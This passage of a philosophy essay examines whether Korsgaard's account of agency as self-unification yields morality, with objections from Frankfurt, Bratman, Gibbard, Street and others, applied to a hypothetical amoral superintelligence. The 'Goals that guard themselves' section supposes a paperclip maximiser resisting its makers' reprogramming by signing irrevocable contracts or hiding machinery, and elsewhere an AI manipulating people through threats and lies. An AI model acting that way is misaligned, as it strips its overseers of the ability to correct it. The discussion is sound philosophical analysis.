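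Korsgaard defines justice, in Plato's sense, as the condition of being able to maintain our unity as agents, not as a further condition that enables us to maintain it. By itself, this definition would make a tyrant just if he could reliably maintain his unity. To avoid that result, she has to show that his unity isn't genuine, and her only reason in the article for thinking so is the comparison with psychosis.

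Korsgaard also acknowledges that the article does not establish ordinary morality. Socrates asks Glaucon whether the just person he has described would embezzle deposits, rob temples or betray his friends, and Glaucon immediately agrees that he would not. She finds Glaucon's complacency alarming, since nobody has explained why a harmonious soul would refrain from these things. She thinks Kant does better because he at least tries to derive moral content from his formal principle, but she does not defend his derivation in the article.

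### Breaking a rule and leaving the game

Pauer-Studer finds it strange to treat bad action as defective action, because people who do evil often reflect carefully on their strategies and plans and may be very well unified. She also thinks that Korsgaard's explanation of bad action conflicts with Korsgaard's defence of morality. Korsgaard defends morality by arguing that a self-governing will is one that follows the categorical imperative, but she explains bad action by saying that a self-governing will can adopt the wrong law, such as honour or prudence. If the will can do that, governing oneself does not guarantee being moral.

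Korsgaard can avoid an outright contradiction, because the timocrat and the oligarch meet the thin requirement of universal law and violate only the moral law. But she still has to show that violating the moral law makes anyone less of an agent.

Pauer-Studer's own solution distinguishes constitutive rules, which make up a practice, from regulative rules, which guide the people who take part in it. A rule of chess can be both. If a player moves a pawn crosswise by mistake, her opponent corrects her and they carry on, but if she keeps doing it, he may conclude that she has stopped playing chess. Similarly, someone who tells a lie breaks a moral rule but still takes part in morality. But someone who rejects morality's basic principle, that people should live by common laws they could all accept, puts her standing as a *moral* agent at risk.

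Someone who violates the categorical imperative is still an agent on Pauer-Studer's view, because the imperative is constitutive of morality and not of agency. A person could therefore be calm, well-organised and thoroughly wicked. Pauer-Studer accepts that this means giving up Korsgaard's answer to the sceptic, and thinks we should not try to prove that morality is inescapable. She argues instead that we have a reason to take part in it, because other people's actions affect us, and without shared principles of respect we would be at the mercy of their arbitrary wills, like mere instruments.

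She intends this as more than an appeal to self-interest, but it is addressed to agents who are vulnerable to one another. A superintelligence that nobody could dominate would not share that vulnerability, so it would lack at least part of the reason. On her account, it could refuse to take part in morality, much as a person can refuse to play chess, and still act just as effectively.

### Two senses of unity

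As Garnett observes, any constitution, good or bad, unifies a group in one sense, because it settles who can act for the whole. This kind of unity does not seem to come in degrees, since a group's members are either bound by shared rules or not. All five of Plato's souls have it, because each has a principle for deciding which desires to act on.

To explain bad action, however, Korsgaard needs unity to come in degrees. Garnett argues that she gets this by changing the question from whether a soul has a constitution to how good its constitution is. To connect the two, she would have to identify a clear sense in which some principles unify a person more than others do, and the moral law most of all, and then show that nobody can be an agent without some unity in that same sense. The argument against particularistic willing can't show this, because it concerns only the difference between having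 a principle and having none.

Garnett gives examples of how the word "unity" can mislead. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash, and a republic deliberately divides power among separate institutions. Both lack unity in some sense, but that does not make them defective as a house or a state. The richer kind of unity may be like cleverness or agility, which are good for an agent to have but not necessary for being an agent.

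He also questions whether the other souls really lose their unity in circumstances where the aristocratic soul keeps it. Whatever happens, the timocrat can go on doing what is honourable, and the oligarch what is prudent. Korsgaard might reply that they will eventually fail, because the oligarch's repressed desires will break out. This is a reasonable claim about human beings. But it rests on facts about human desires rather than on what any agent must be like, so it gives us no reason to expect the same of a machine that has nothing to repress.

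### Whether anyone can be evil

Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that a theory which claims to cover all action fails on its own terms if it cannot adequately explain some morally important kind of action. He thinks Korsgaard's theory cannot adequately explain evil actions or evil people. He concludes that if self-constitution is the key to agency, we should abandon the Platonic and Kantian elements of her account.

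Korsgaard accepts that people can be evil. She says that the tyrant acts, because he chooses on a principle and is in a certain sense unified by it. But on a scale of agency that runs from the just person down to a mere heap of impulses, the worst soul must come near the bottom. This implies that the worse a man is, the less fully his actions are his own, which is the opposite of how we usually think about responsibility. A man who spends twenty years planning a massacre seems as fully responsible for it as anyone is for anything, and we would not excuse him by saying that he was barely an agent.

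She could reply that authorship depends only on having a constitution, so the tyrant is fully responsible for what he does. That would answer Rose-Barry, at least on responsibility, but it would also mean that an agent can be the full author of its actions while giving morality no weight.

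## Unity without morality: caring, planning and the consistent villain

Harry Frankfurt, who devised the case of the mother who cannot give up her child, thinks an agent can be the full author of its actions while giving morality no weight. In his view, people become unified by caring about things, and they can care about terrible things without inner conflict. Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions by thinking about plans or consistency.

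### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, starts, as Korsgaard does, from the human ability to step back from a desire. He regards what people find in themselves as raw material. They can identify with it whether they welcome it or merely put up with it. Someone who rejects a desire treats it as foreign to him, and if it still moves him, it does so against his will.

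Frankfurt imagines a father who suddenly has a desire to kill the son he loves. Firing a pistol might well satisfy the desire, but the father is revolted by it. Frankfurt denies that the father has even a weak reason to fire, because killing his son is not one of his goals. Korsgaard would agree that a desire alone gives us no reason, but she tests a desire by asking whether we can will the maxim of acting on it as a law. Frankfurt thinks practical reason gets its authority from love, which he regards as a matter of the will, made up of desires, intentions and commitments.

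A person is wholehearted, in Frankfurt's sense, when he is satisfied with what he cares about, which only requires that he have no disposition to change it. He doesn't also have to approve of his desires, then of that approval, and so on.

A wicked person can meet this condition. Suppose another father wants to kill a business rival, accepts the desire, and does not wish to be a different sort of man. Killing the rival is then one of his goals, and on Frankfurt's account he has a reason to kill him. A decent man who agonises over whether to report his brother to the police may be much less unified than this killer.

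In *Morality and the Logic of Caring* (2006), a reply to Frankfurt's lectures, Korsgaard argued that caring about anything has a logic that commits us to more than the thing we happen to care about, and ultimately to values that everyone can share. If she is right, morality binds the killer whether or not he cares about it, because he cares about something. Frankfurt did not accept that morality has this kind of foundation. According to Piller's *Morality's Place* (2008), Frankfurt is sceptical of Kant's attempt to base morality on the laws of practical reason, and thinks we endorse a way of life by an exercise of will rather than reason.

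A 2010 review of *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, the book that contains the exchange, finds that Korsgaard misunderstood how Frankfurt relates the self to the will. The reviewer also thinks Frankfurt needs to explain more clearly what wholehearted identification is. This matters because if wholeheartedness only means having no wish to change, a person might achieve it by never thinking about himself.

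Even if Korsgaard is right about the logic of caring, the killer may still be unified. Suppose he adores his daughter and thinks her pain gives everyone a reason to help her, but sees no such reason in the pain of his rival's daughter. Korsgaard could say that his attitudes are inconsistent, but people can hold inconsistent beliefs for a lifetime without noticing, and the killer may never feel divided or hesitate over what to do. She would have shown that he is making a mistake, but she would need a further argument to show that the mistake makes him less able to act as one person.

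Frankfurt also distinguishes rationality from intelligence. When he tries to swat an insect, it keeps adjusting its movements to escape, and he calls this behaviour intelligent even though the insect cannot deliberate or form any view of its own desires. He therefore thinks a creature can pursue what it wants effectively without having the sort of self that could be wholehearted or divided.

### Plans and policies

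A person could be wholehearted about one thing today and about something quite different tomorrow. In Michael Bratman's theory of agency, people stay unified over time largely by planning. Millgram's *Segmented Agency* (2013) sets out the theory in detail before criticising it.

For Bratman, a plan is a stable intention, which we carry out unless we have some special reason to reconsider. We need plans because our values often leave a choice open. A driver going from Palo Alto to San Francisco can take either of two freeways, and if nothing she values favours one of them, she has to pick one and stay on it. Plans must also meet certain norms. The driver cannot consistently plan to be in both cities at noon, and if she plans to be in San Francisco by then, she has to settle on some way of getting there. Philosophers call this last requirement means-end coherence, and it is close to Kant's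 hypothetical imperative.

A policy is an open-ended plan for a class of cases. Some policies govern our deliberation by settling what counts as a reason and how much weight it gets. Millgram compares them to the rules a hiring committee might adopt, such as giving great weight to an applicant's field and ignoring rank. On Bratman's account, we identify with a desire when we have a policy of treating it as a reason. The policy must also support its own continued influence and not conflict with our other policies of this kind. Since such policies last for years and shape most of what we do, Bratman suggests that they represent our own standpoint. He offers this as one way to govern oneself and allows that there may be others.

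A swindler can satisfy all of this. His policies might be to treat a stranger's trust purely as an opportunity, never to work in his home town, and to put half the takings aside for his retirement. These policies are consistent, he takes the necessary means, and they have guided him for thirty years. He has what Jeremy, the student who wasted his evening, was missing. If planning is what unifies a life, Korsgaard's moral law seems unnecessary for unity.

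Korsgaard answered in *The Normative Constitution of Agency* (2014), her contribution to a volume on Bratman's philosophy. She distinguishes a naturalistic conception, on which a person is an agent when certain of his mental states cause his movements, from a normative conception, on which he makes himself an agent by following certain laws. She argues that we need both to explain why an action is a person's own activity and why we can treat it as an expression of who he is. On her account, a natural creature must unify himself to count as the cause of his movements, and he does so by conforming to the laws of reason.

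Millgram gives some independent support to the worry behind this answer. He points out that Bratman moves without much argument from the claim that certain policies hold a person together to the claim that they speak for him. A cover holds a book together and a police force may hold a state together, but neither speaks for the whole. Millgram also imagines someone who spends years of lazy afternoons working out in detail how he would give away a fortune. These policies are only a fantasy, even though they are stable, he has no wish to change them, and he would probably follow them if he ever became rich.

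Korsgaard has a good case that lasting causal influence does not by itself give a policy authority. But the swindler's policies are real, and he follows them because he takes them to settle what he has reason to do. He also meets the thin requirement of universal law. If a natural creature needs laws to unify himself, the swindler has them. To show that they are the wrong laws, Korsgaard would need a premise about other people that her answer to Bratman does not seem to supply.

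### The ideally coherent Caligula

A critic might suspect that ordinary criminals like the killer and the swindler have hidden conflicts that would emerge if we knew them better. In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures on normativity, Allan Gibbard imagined a case without such conflicts. His ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. Gibbard stipulated that this Caligula has thought everything through and that his values do not conflict. Unlike the tyrant in Korsgaard's reading of Plato, he has not lost his grip on reality.

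The villain's maxim meets the thin requirement, since he would inflict suffering on every similar occasion. Unlike the customer who pushes to the front of the queue, he doesn't depend on anyone else's restraint. If everybody became a torturer, there would be more suffering, and he might welcome that even if it harmed him somewhat. A test that rules out exploiting a practice may therefore not rule out his maxim. His maxim does fail Korsgaard's moral law, because his victims could not join him in a workable cooperative system, but he doesn't want to belong to one.

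Gibbard's example doesn't prove that such a person is possible. Korsgaard could say that the description contains a hidden contradiction, as "the largest whole number" does. In *The Sources of Normativity* she argues that anyone who values anything must value his own humanity as the source of his reasons, and must therefore value the humanity of others. If that is right, Caligula is incoherent however calm he feels. To answer the example, she has to show that valuing anything at all conflicts with wanting other people to suffer, not just that most cruel people are confused or unhappy.

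Sharon Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible. She and Korsgaard are both constructivists about reasons, meaning they hold that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from her own standpoint as someone who already values things, rather than on facts independent of anyone's values. Korsgaard thinks moral conclusions follow from every such standpoint, while Street thinks nothing substantive follows from valuing as such, so an agent's reasons depend on the particular values it starts with. Street's view, known as Humean constructivism, implies that Caligula may have most reason to torture people.

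Many philosophers take this result to refute Street's view. A commenter on the blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) reports that part of her reply is to set aside our intuitions about strictly moral reasons, since these may differ from a person's reasons overall. We could then say that Caligula acts monstrously without saying that he is making a mistake by his own standards. The commenter is unsure whether to call such a creature immoral or to think of it as a cleverer shark.

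In the post, exapologist finds Street's view less alarming because evolution gave human beings certain basic evaluative judgements in common. Given those judgements, he thinks, some reasons apply to every member of our species. This may explain why people like Caligula are rare. But these shared judgements offer no reassurance about a being that evolution did not shape. If the paperclip maximiser has reasons at all, Street's view suggests that they would come from its interest in paperclips.

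Street accepts most of what Korsgaard says about reasons and the importance of coherence, and rejects only the claim that coherence leads to morality. Some philosophers sympathetic to Kant agree that Korsgaard tries to derive too much from the individual agent. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, argues that Kantian constructivism cannot derive definite normative facts from agency and that its individualistic picture of agents cannot account for the social side of morality. Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, refers to his earlier argument that agency has social conditions. On that argument, being an agent commits us to no particular behaviour, only to negotiating with others about what agency is. If either of them is right, Caligula's failing lies in his relations with other people, and we would not find it by looking for a conflict among his values.

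### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Caligula's aim is so repellent that it is hard to judge his rationality separately from his morals. This is easier with the man who is indifferent to his pain on future Tuesdays, because he harms only himself. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) stipulated that no false belief explains the man's preference for an operation on Tuesday over one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt much more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is just a name in a conventional calendar. If Parfit was right to call the preference irrational, a person can be consistent and still be wrong about what he has reason to want.

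Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, reports that she distinguished two versions of the case. In the first, the man is indifferent only beforehand, so different stages of him are in conflict. At midnight on Monday his preferences change, and he is horrified to find that he has an agonising operation booked for Tuesday. On Monday he may even have hidden the telephone to stop himself cancelling it.

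This seems to be the version Parfit described, since he says the man cares in the normal way about his pain throughout every Tuesday. On this version, Korsgaard can explain what is wrong with the man, because he makes plans that he will try to undo and so lacks unity over time. Bratman could give much the same explanation.

In Street's second version, the man, whom she names Indy, remains indifferent on Tuesday itself. Perhaps because of a strange evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain once a week, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't mind it, then or later. Indy is consistent from one day to the next, and once we picture him in detail, he no longer seems so clearly irrational.

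Chappell replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preferences may reflect a real difference in how pain feels to him. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, we need a man who experiences pain the same way every day and discounts a pain only because he believes it falls on a Tuesday.

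Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. On the Tuesday, a machine would prevent Indy's usual detachment, perhaps by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he is sensibly avoiding the worse suffering and does care about what happens to him on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as ever.

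This is a strong reply to the suggestion that Indy is perfectly sensible. It is weaker against Street's broader view, because she could agree that a man who chose Tuesday would be very strange but deny that he had made a mistake. Chappell relies here on an intuition, though one that most of us probably share.

For Korsgaard's purposes, it matters more that the man who chooses Tuesday could be fully unified. He ranks his options by the same rule every day of the week. If he protests in the machine, it is because he has a false belief about the date, not because his values have changed. A realist like Parfit, who holds that there are truths about reasons independent of anyone's attitudes, can say that both this man and Caligula are wrong about what matters without finding any disunity in either of them. According to a review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, Parfit thought that views like Street's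 had to be mistaken or nothing would matter. Still, Street and Parfit could agree that the villain is unified and disagree only about what he has reason to do. Neither position supports Korsgaard's claim that the villain's unity is defective.

### Doing without unity

Korsgaard, Frankfurt and Bratman disagree about what unifies people, but all three treat disunity as a defect. Millgram rejects this assumption. He thinks human beings survive by specialising in one niche after another, often a social role such as a profession. Each niche has its own standards, and people who leave one may have to throw out most of the goals and policies they had there. Their agency therefore comes in segments, without a single plan for the whole life.

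His main example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor has sensible policies for an academic career. He takes his old doctoral supervisor's advice, he doesn't make major decisions on the basis of wild rumours, and he keeps politics out of his career. Then he loses his post and has to wear a star. His supervisor tells him that things are bound to improve. The rumours about what happened to people who were "resettled" are wilder than any he has heard before. All his policies count against fleeing, but he needs to drop them and flee.

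Millgram argues that Bratman's theory cannot explain how this decision could be fully the professor's own, since none of his policies supports it. Yet we would say that he was at last thinking for himself. Giving him a broader policy, such as stopping to look around in an emergency, does not help. Nobody can have thought about circumstances they could not anticipate, and a policy meant to cover them all would be foolish. Even if there is a suitable policy for each situation he might face, there may not be one that suits them all.

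Millgram suggests that people often know when to move on from signals such as boredom and frustration. These signals can lead them to act before they have any principle for their actions, and they may say afterwards that they just found themselves doing it. For a while, their old and new standards compete. Korsgaard would see a person losing their unity as an agent, but Millgram thinks this may be how creatures like us adapt intelligently.

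Korsgaard has a partial answer, because she treats maxims as only provisionally universal and never required people to stick to them whatever happens. The discovery that his life is in danger is an excellent reason for the professor to revise his. She could say that he is unified by being able to will his new maxim as a law, even if it contradicts everything he did before. This works if he already recognises danger as a good reason to change course. But Millgram claims that people can be wrong "all the way down", including about what would count as a good reason to change their minds. If they can respond well even then, some of our best decisions come before the principle that would unify them.

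People can also be divided at a single time and still choose well. In *On How Practical Identities Form a Successful Guide for Practical Deliberation*, Van Gils (2019) discusses a woman raised as a Christian who later becomes a revolutionary. One of her commitments forbids killing and the other sometimes calls for violence. Van Gils argues that she can know what to do without ranking them, because she can explore ways of acting that express both. The ideal of unity would not settle which to put first either, just as Juliet could unify herself by choosing Romeo or by choosing her family. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett likewise argue that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes the appropriate response.

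Korsgaard and Frankfurt are more relaxed about such conflicts than their theories may suggest. Van Gils quotes Korsgaard's advice to harmonise our identities "when we can", and Frankfurt's suggestion that people who cannot overcome their divisions should hang on to their sense of humour. But tolerating conflict makes it harder to use unity as an argument for morality. Someone who cares about her children, her patients and strangers in need will often feel torn, because what is good for one can be bad for another. Caligula has only one aim and so avoids most of these conflicts. If Korsgaard means by unity a lack of inner conflict, he may well be more unified than the caring person. If she means something else, she needs to define it without building in concern for other people.

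## Public reasons: the step from consistency to concern for others

Korsgaard recognizes that a person can act on universal laws, without inner conflict, and still treat other people as enemies. To get from consistency to morality, she adds the claim that reasons are public and can bind more than one person. In *Self-Constitution* she defends this claim by examining how one person stays unified over time, and then extends the result to other people.

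### Consistent enemies

In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, Garnett quotes Korsgaard's discussion of a case in which you and I want the same object, and I think this gives me a reason to shoot you. Consistency requires me to admit that you have an equally good reason to shoot me. I admit it, and conclude that we are at war and that I had better "try very hard to shoot you first". I have been perfectly consistent without giving your life any weight. Korsgaard made the same point earlier, in *The Sources of Normativity*, against Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive morality from consistency.

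My reason in this example is private: it has force only for me. You can recognise it and predict what I will do, but it has no bearing on what you should do. Korsgaard compares private reasons to toothbrushes, which are all much alike although each of us must have our own. Public reasons are reasons "whose normative force can extend across the boundaries between people". If reasons are public, I have to take your reason to stay alive into account when I decide whether to shoot.

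Philosophers disagree about how much public reasons require of us. Ayars (2024), in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, recalls that Thomas Nagel once thought everyone has equal reason to promote whatever anyone has reason to do. On that view, if climbing Kilimanjaro were your lifelong goal, I would have as much reason as you to get you up the mountain. Nagel later gave this view up, and Ayars defends the weaker thesis that a reason for one person to do something is always a reason for everyone else not to interfere. If we are shipwrecked and fighting over the last plank, your need for it gives me some reason to let you have it, though I may have a stronger reason to hold on.

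Even the weaker thesis would rule out purely private reasons, though it is hard to test with examples. If someone has a reason to rob a bank, it seems odd that I should have any reason not to stop him. But a defender can always reply that I have an extremely weak one, so the thesis needs an argument.

### The argument from unity over time

Korsgaard's earlier argument, in *The Sources of Normativity*, drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that there could not be a language only one person could understand. She argued that, similarly, no reason could bind only one person. Ayars reports that philosophers have widely rejected this argument, and points out that an egoist who thinks other people's reasons don't bind him does not seem confused about what a reason is. De Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, also agrees with the critics, but finds a separate argument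 in her work that does not rely on Wittgenstein.

The argument in chapter 9 of *Self-Constitution* is more relevant here because it connects public reasons with unity. It can be set out in five steps, each of which might fail.

1. An agent must hold together over time, because almost everything she does takes time. *But she may only need to hold together for as long as a particular project lasts.*
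2. She holds together only if she treats the reasons of her past and future selves as reasons for her now. *But a goal that never changes, or a private reason of the right kind, might do the same work.*
3. Reasons that her different selves share in this way are public. *But a reason might reach across one whole life without reaching anybody else's.*
4. Her relation to her later self is not importantly different from her relation to other people. *But she shares a body and a life with her later self.*
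5. She must therefore treat other people's reasons as public too, which leads to the moral law. *But she might dismiss their values as irrational, or arrive at a different morality.*

The best support for the first step is Korsgaard's reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. It begins with people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. One such man tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other. If two halves of a brain send contradictory signals to the same limbs, neither gets anything done, so they have to reach some agreement. Korsgaard thinks something similar holds over time. Even if a succession of different agents occupied my body, each would need the others' cooperation to have a career, a friendship or any other kind of life. She concludes that I am one continuing person because I have one life to lead, and not the other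 way round.

This is a persuasive account of why people need some unity over time, but it leaves open how they have to achieve it. To answer that question, Korsgaard turns to an example in which someone tries to force his later self to cooperate.

### The Russian nobleman

The example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, and *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes it at length. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is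 "his corrupted later self".

In middle age he inherits the land. His ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document. She refuses because she made her promise to the young man he once was, and she thinks only that young man could release her from it. Parfit approves of her refusal. On his view, psychological connections such as memories and intentions are what matter in personal identity. These can weaken over the years until it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

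Korsgaard is more interested in what the young man is doing to himself. He thinks he has a reason to give the land away, and he expects his older self to have a reason to keep it. He treats that later reason as a fact to plan around, not as a reason, and tries to ensure that his younger self wins. His younger and older selves are therefore in the same position as the two people with guns. Korsgaard says that civil war characterises his soul, and that this is why he fails as an agent.

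Korsgaard explains the point further in an interview with Marshall, *treating people as ends in themselves*. The nobleman puts his wife in an impossible position, since she must either break her promise to the younger man or ignore the older man's right to do as he likes with his own estates. Korsgaard thinks that, for similar reasons, he cannot interact properly with himself. He could avoid this by regarding his later values as irrational, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Or he could accept that those values will give him reasons, and take them into account now. But she argues that he cannot regard his later values as merely different and remain a unified agent.

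The young man's own words make it doubtful that he does this. He calls his later self "corrupted", which seems to condemn the change, not just predict it. If so, he is closer to Odysseus than Korsgaard allows, and he may not be divided in her sense. She can reply that Parfit meant the example to work without appealing to irrationality, and that we can imagine a nobleman who makes no such judgement. That is fair, but it means that her diagnosis depends on what the man thinks of his later values and does not follow from the document or the promise.

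Beck finds a different problem. If the older man really is another self, the younger one has no right to give away the older man's land, because on Parfit's view nobody can bind someone else by a promise. The wife may also have become a new self after twenty years or so, in which case her promise no longer binds her. This gives some support to Korsgaard's view that people cannot live together easily if they treat their later selves as strangers, but it doesn't show that the solution is to treat reasons as public.

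### The feudal nobleman

Garnett tests the proposed solution by changing the young nobleman's politics. Suppose that reading socialist books has only strengthened his old-fashioned sense of what a lord owes his people. He now thinks he should give his inheritance to his serfs because they are *his* serfs. This reason is private. It commits him to thinking that every nobleman has reason to give his own inheritance to his own serfs, but gives him no reason to care about anyone else's serfs.

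The feudal nobleman's older self will also be a nobleman with serfs, so the same principle applies to him. If the older man keeps the land, he fails to act on a reason he has, and the younger man can regard him as irrational. By Korsgaard's own standard, the nobleman is like Odysseus and isn't at war with himself, and he has achieved this without any public reasons.

Korsgaard might say that his reason is at least public among his own selves, since it has force for him at twenty and at fifty. That would be true, but only in the sense that the reason lasts through his life. Prudent reasons are public in this sense too. A prudent egoist cares about a pain next year as much as a pain today, and doesn't care at all about other people's pains. Parfit noticed that this is a halfway position. If someone may ignore a pain because it is another person's, he asked, why may they not also ignore one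 because it is not happening now? Korsgaard can answer that an agent with no concern for her future could not carry out a plan. But the egoist already has that concern, so the need to carry out plans does not require her to care about others as well.

Garnett also points out that public reasons would not prevent this kind of conflict. A kind and honest woman whose doctors tell her that a brain disease will probably make her cruel and greedy might have a duty to put her money in a trust now, so that she cannot later take it from her children. Like the nobleman, she would be plotting against her future self, and she would be doing so because she is good. Korsgaard would say that she is not divided in the relevant way, because she judges the later self to be defective. Garnett grants that this may be a kind of rational unity, but he objects that the nobleman has it too, and that Korsgaard still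 has to explain why an agent without it would be less able to act.

### Goals that guard themselves

Writers on AI risk expect artificial agents to behave rather like the nobleman. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most systems with goals would try to protect those goals from change. In his example, a machine that loves books has a strong reason to stop an arsonist from altering it so that it enjoys burning them. Bostrom makes the same argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, under the name "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self still has that goal, so it usually has a reason to keep it. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as when an agent could win others' trust by changing what it wants.

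Suppose the paperclip maximiser learns that its makers intend to reprogram it next year to make staples. It might sign contracts with steel suppliers that its later self cannot cancel, or hide machinery where a staple-maker would not find it. It need not think that wanting staples is irrational, only that wanting them will lead it to make fewer paperclips. Korsgaard says nobody can take this attitude towards their own future values and remain a unified agent. The attitude fits the maximiser better than it fits Parfit's Russian.

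However, Korsgaard's reply to Parfit gives a reason to doubt that the machine is at war with *itself*. She argues that a person can change drastically and remain the same person if she makes the change herself. A coward who takes medicine to become brave has changed herself, but a surgeon who rewrites her character against her will breaks the continuity that keeps her the same person. The staple-maker would not be a later stage of the same agent by this standard, because the machine's makers would have imposed the new goal. A woman who hides from such a surgeon is defending herself, and the machine seems to be doing the same.

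The harder case is a machine whose own learning makes its goal drift. It might begin by valuing paperclips and gradually come to value any neat little object. If it foresees this and sets traps for its later self, it does look like the nobleman, and the two stages may waste much effort frustrating each other.

The nobleman could only limit what his older self would be able to do, but a machine that can inspect and copy its own program might prevent its goal from changing. If it succeeds, every later stage will want paperclips, and no stage will have to fight another. The machine can still abandon a plan when it learns something new about the price of steel. Its stages work together like people passing buckets to put out a fire. Because they all want the same result, none of them has to give weight to what another wants simply because the other wants it.

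Korsgaard could object that this is only the unity of an obsession. Most of us would not want to be bound forever by what we cared about at twenty, and a person who could never revise her deepest aims would have given up something valuable. This seems right about a good human life, but her argument needs the stronger claim that such an agent would not be unified, and a permanent goal seems to unify an agent very well. If anything, an agent that followed her advice to stay unified but had no concern for others would have one more reason to resist correction.

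A shared goal makes the paperclip maximiser's reasons public in a limited way. Two egoists who want the same steel are rivals, but two copies of the maximiser would not compete for it, because neither cares which of them makes the paperclips. Each can treat the other's plans much as it treats its own. They would extend this treatment only to others that wanted paperclips.

### From later selves to other people

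Korsgaard tells Marshall that there is "no important difference" between our relation to our later selves and our relation to other people, but her own account of personal unity seems to imply one. On that account, the two halves of a brain have to agree because they have one body to act with, and a person's successive selves have to cooperate because they share that body and want a life that lasts. Two strangers do not share a body, so each can act without the other's agreement.

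Korsgaard says that agents come in different sizes. When people live on the same territory, they need a way to settle conflicts and make decisions together, so they form a state, which can then act as a unit. The pressure to unite therefore depends on how much the parties need to act together. For human beings that need is usually great. How much a superintelligence would need anyone else depends on how powerful it is, and we cannot infer that need from the idea of unity over time.

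*The Politics of the Self* describes creatures with no such need, called Anchorites, who live alone at great distances from one another on a large planet. They form no relationships, never cooperate, and have no wish to. An Anchorite could presumably still spend forty years building a tower, following its original plan and expecting its later self to finish the roof. It would need reasons that held from one year to the next, but it is hard to see why those reasons would also have to bind other Anchorites.

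Korsgaard might answer that the Anchorites' reasons are still public, since they would have to share them if they ever met. But this would show only that they can share reasons, not that they already do, and a creature that could take account of its neighbour's reasons may still have no reason to do so. Explaining publicity through Bratman's model of shared intentions, as *Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons* does, would not help either, because the Anchorites have no intentions in common.

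Korsgaard concedes part of this in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (2007), a commentary on the philosopher Stephen Darwall. She thinks that everyone who reflects has authority over herself and is answerable to herself. But she grants that this shows only that I owe it to myself, not to you, to treat you in a certain way. Similarly, a curator may have a duty to look after a painting without owing the painting anything.

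To close the gap, Korsgaard accepts Darwall's idea of a second-personal reason, a reason that I give you by addressing a demand to you. If I expect you to accept my demand as a reason, and not just obey out of fear, I have to regard you as someone who can govern herself as I do. According to Darwall, this commits me to treating you as an equal. But Korsgaard points out that on his account, making such demands seems optional. She thinks her own view avoids this problem because nobody can avoid being answerable to herself, though she admits that this relation to oneself does not extend to what we owe to others.

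An amoral machine could take the option that worries Korsgaard, using threats and payments to get what it wanted from people and predicting their behaviour without asking them to recognise its authority. It would probably also talk to them. Korsgaard is tempted to say that talking to someone, with the expectation of being understood, already commits the speaker to treating the listener as an equal. She finds lying especially perverse because a liar uses another person's mind as a tool. Perhaps this involves a kind of contradiction, but the contradiction is in the liar's relationship with the listener and need not disrupt the liar's long-term plans.

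Ayars offers an argument for giving weight to other people's reasons that doesn't depend on unity. On her view, to judge that Aisha should climb Kilimanjaro is to decide, on Aisha's behalf, that she climb it, even though I can't carry out the decision for her. Similarly, anyone who judges that Aisha has a reason to climb is committed to counting that reason against getting in her way. If this is right, I was wrong to grant that you had a reason to live but give it no weight. The argument rests on a disputed theory of what it is to judge that somebody should do something. It also applies only to those who make such judgements, and the paperclip maximiser could predict that Aisha will climb without ever thinking that she should.

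### Public reasons for what?

Even if the argument shows that all reasons are public, a unified agent might still be a consequentialist, someone who holds that the right act is the one with the best results. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, finds nothing in the idea of public reasons to rule this out. A consequentialist can will that everyone share her principle, since more good would result if they did.

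Korsgaard again replies by arguing from the self to other people. Someone who values truth only when it is useful must first tell herself the truth about whether it is useful. Truth therefore comes before usefulness within one person, and Korsgaard concludes that usefulness cannot be the basic principle between people either. Cummiskey answers that this is a point about how we have to make decisions, and that what makes an act right may be something else. His argument seems stronger here, so public reasons leave a good deal of morality unsettled, including whether we may sacrifice one person to save five.

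Even if reasons must be public, a superintelligence may not have to respect our ends. A fanatical paperclip maximiser could hold that everyone has reason to make paperclips. Its reason would then be as public as a reason can be, and it would welcome universal agreement because that would mean more paperclips. Korsgaard says we must regard other people's values either as irrational or as giving us reasons. The maximiser would regard ours as irrational, including our wish to stay alive. Korsgaard would object that no correct process of reasoning could make paperclips an end for every rational being, and she is surely right. But to show that the maximiser must also respect our ends, she has to return to her claim that anyone who values anything must value humanity, which was already in dispute before the argument about time began.

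## What it means for an agent to be effective

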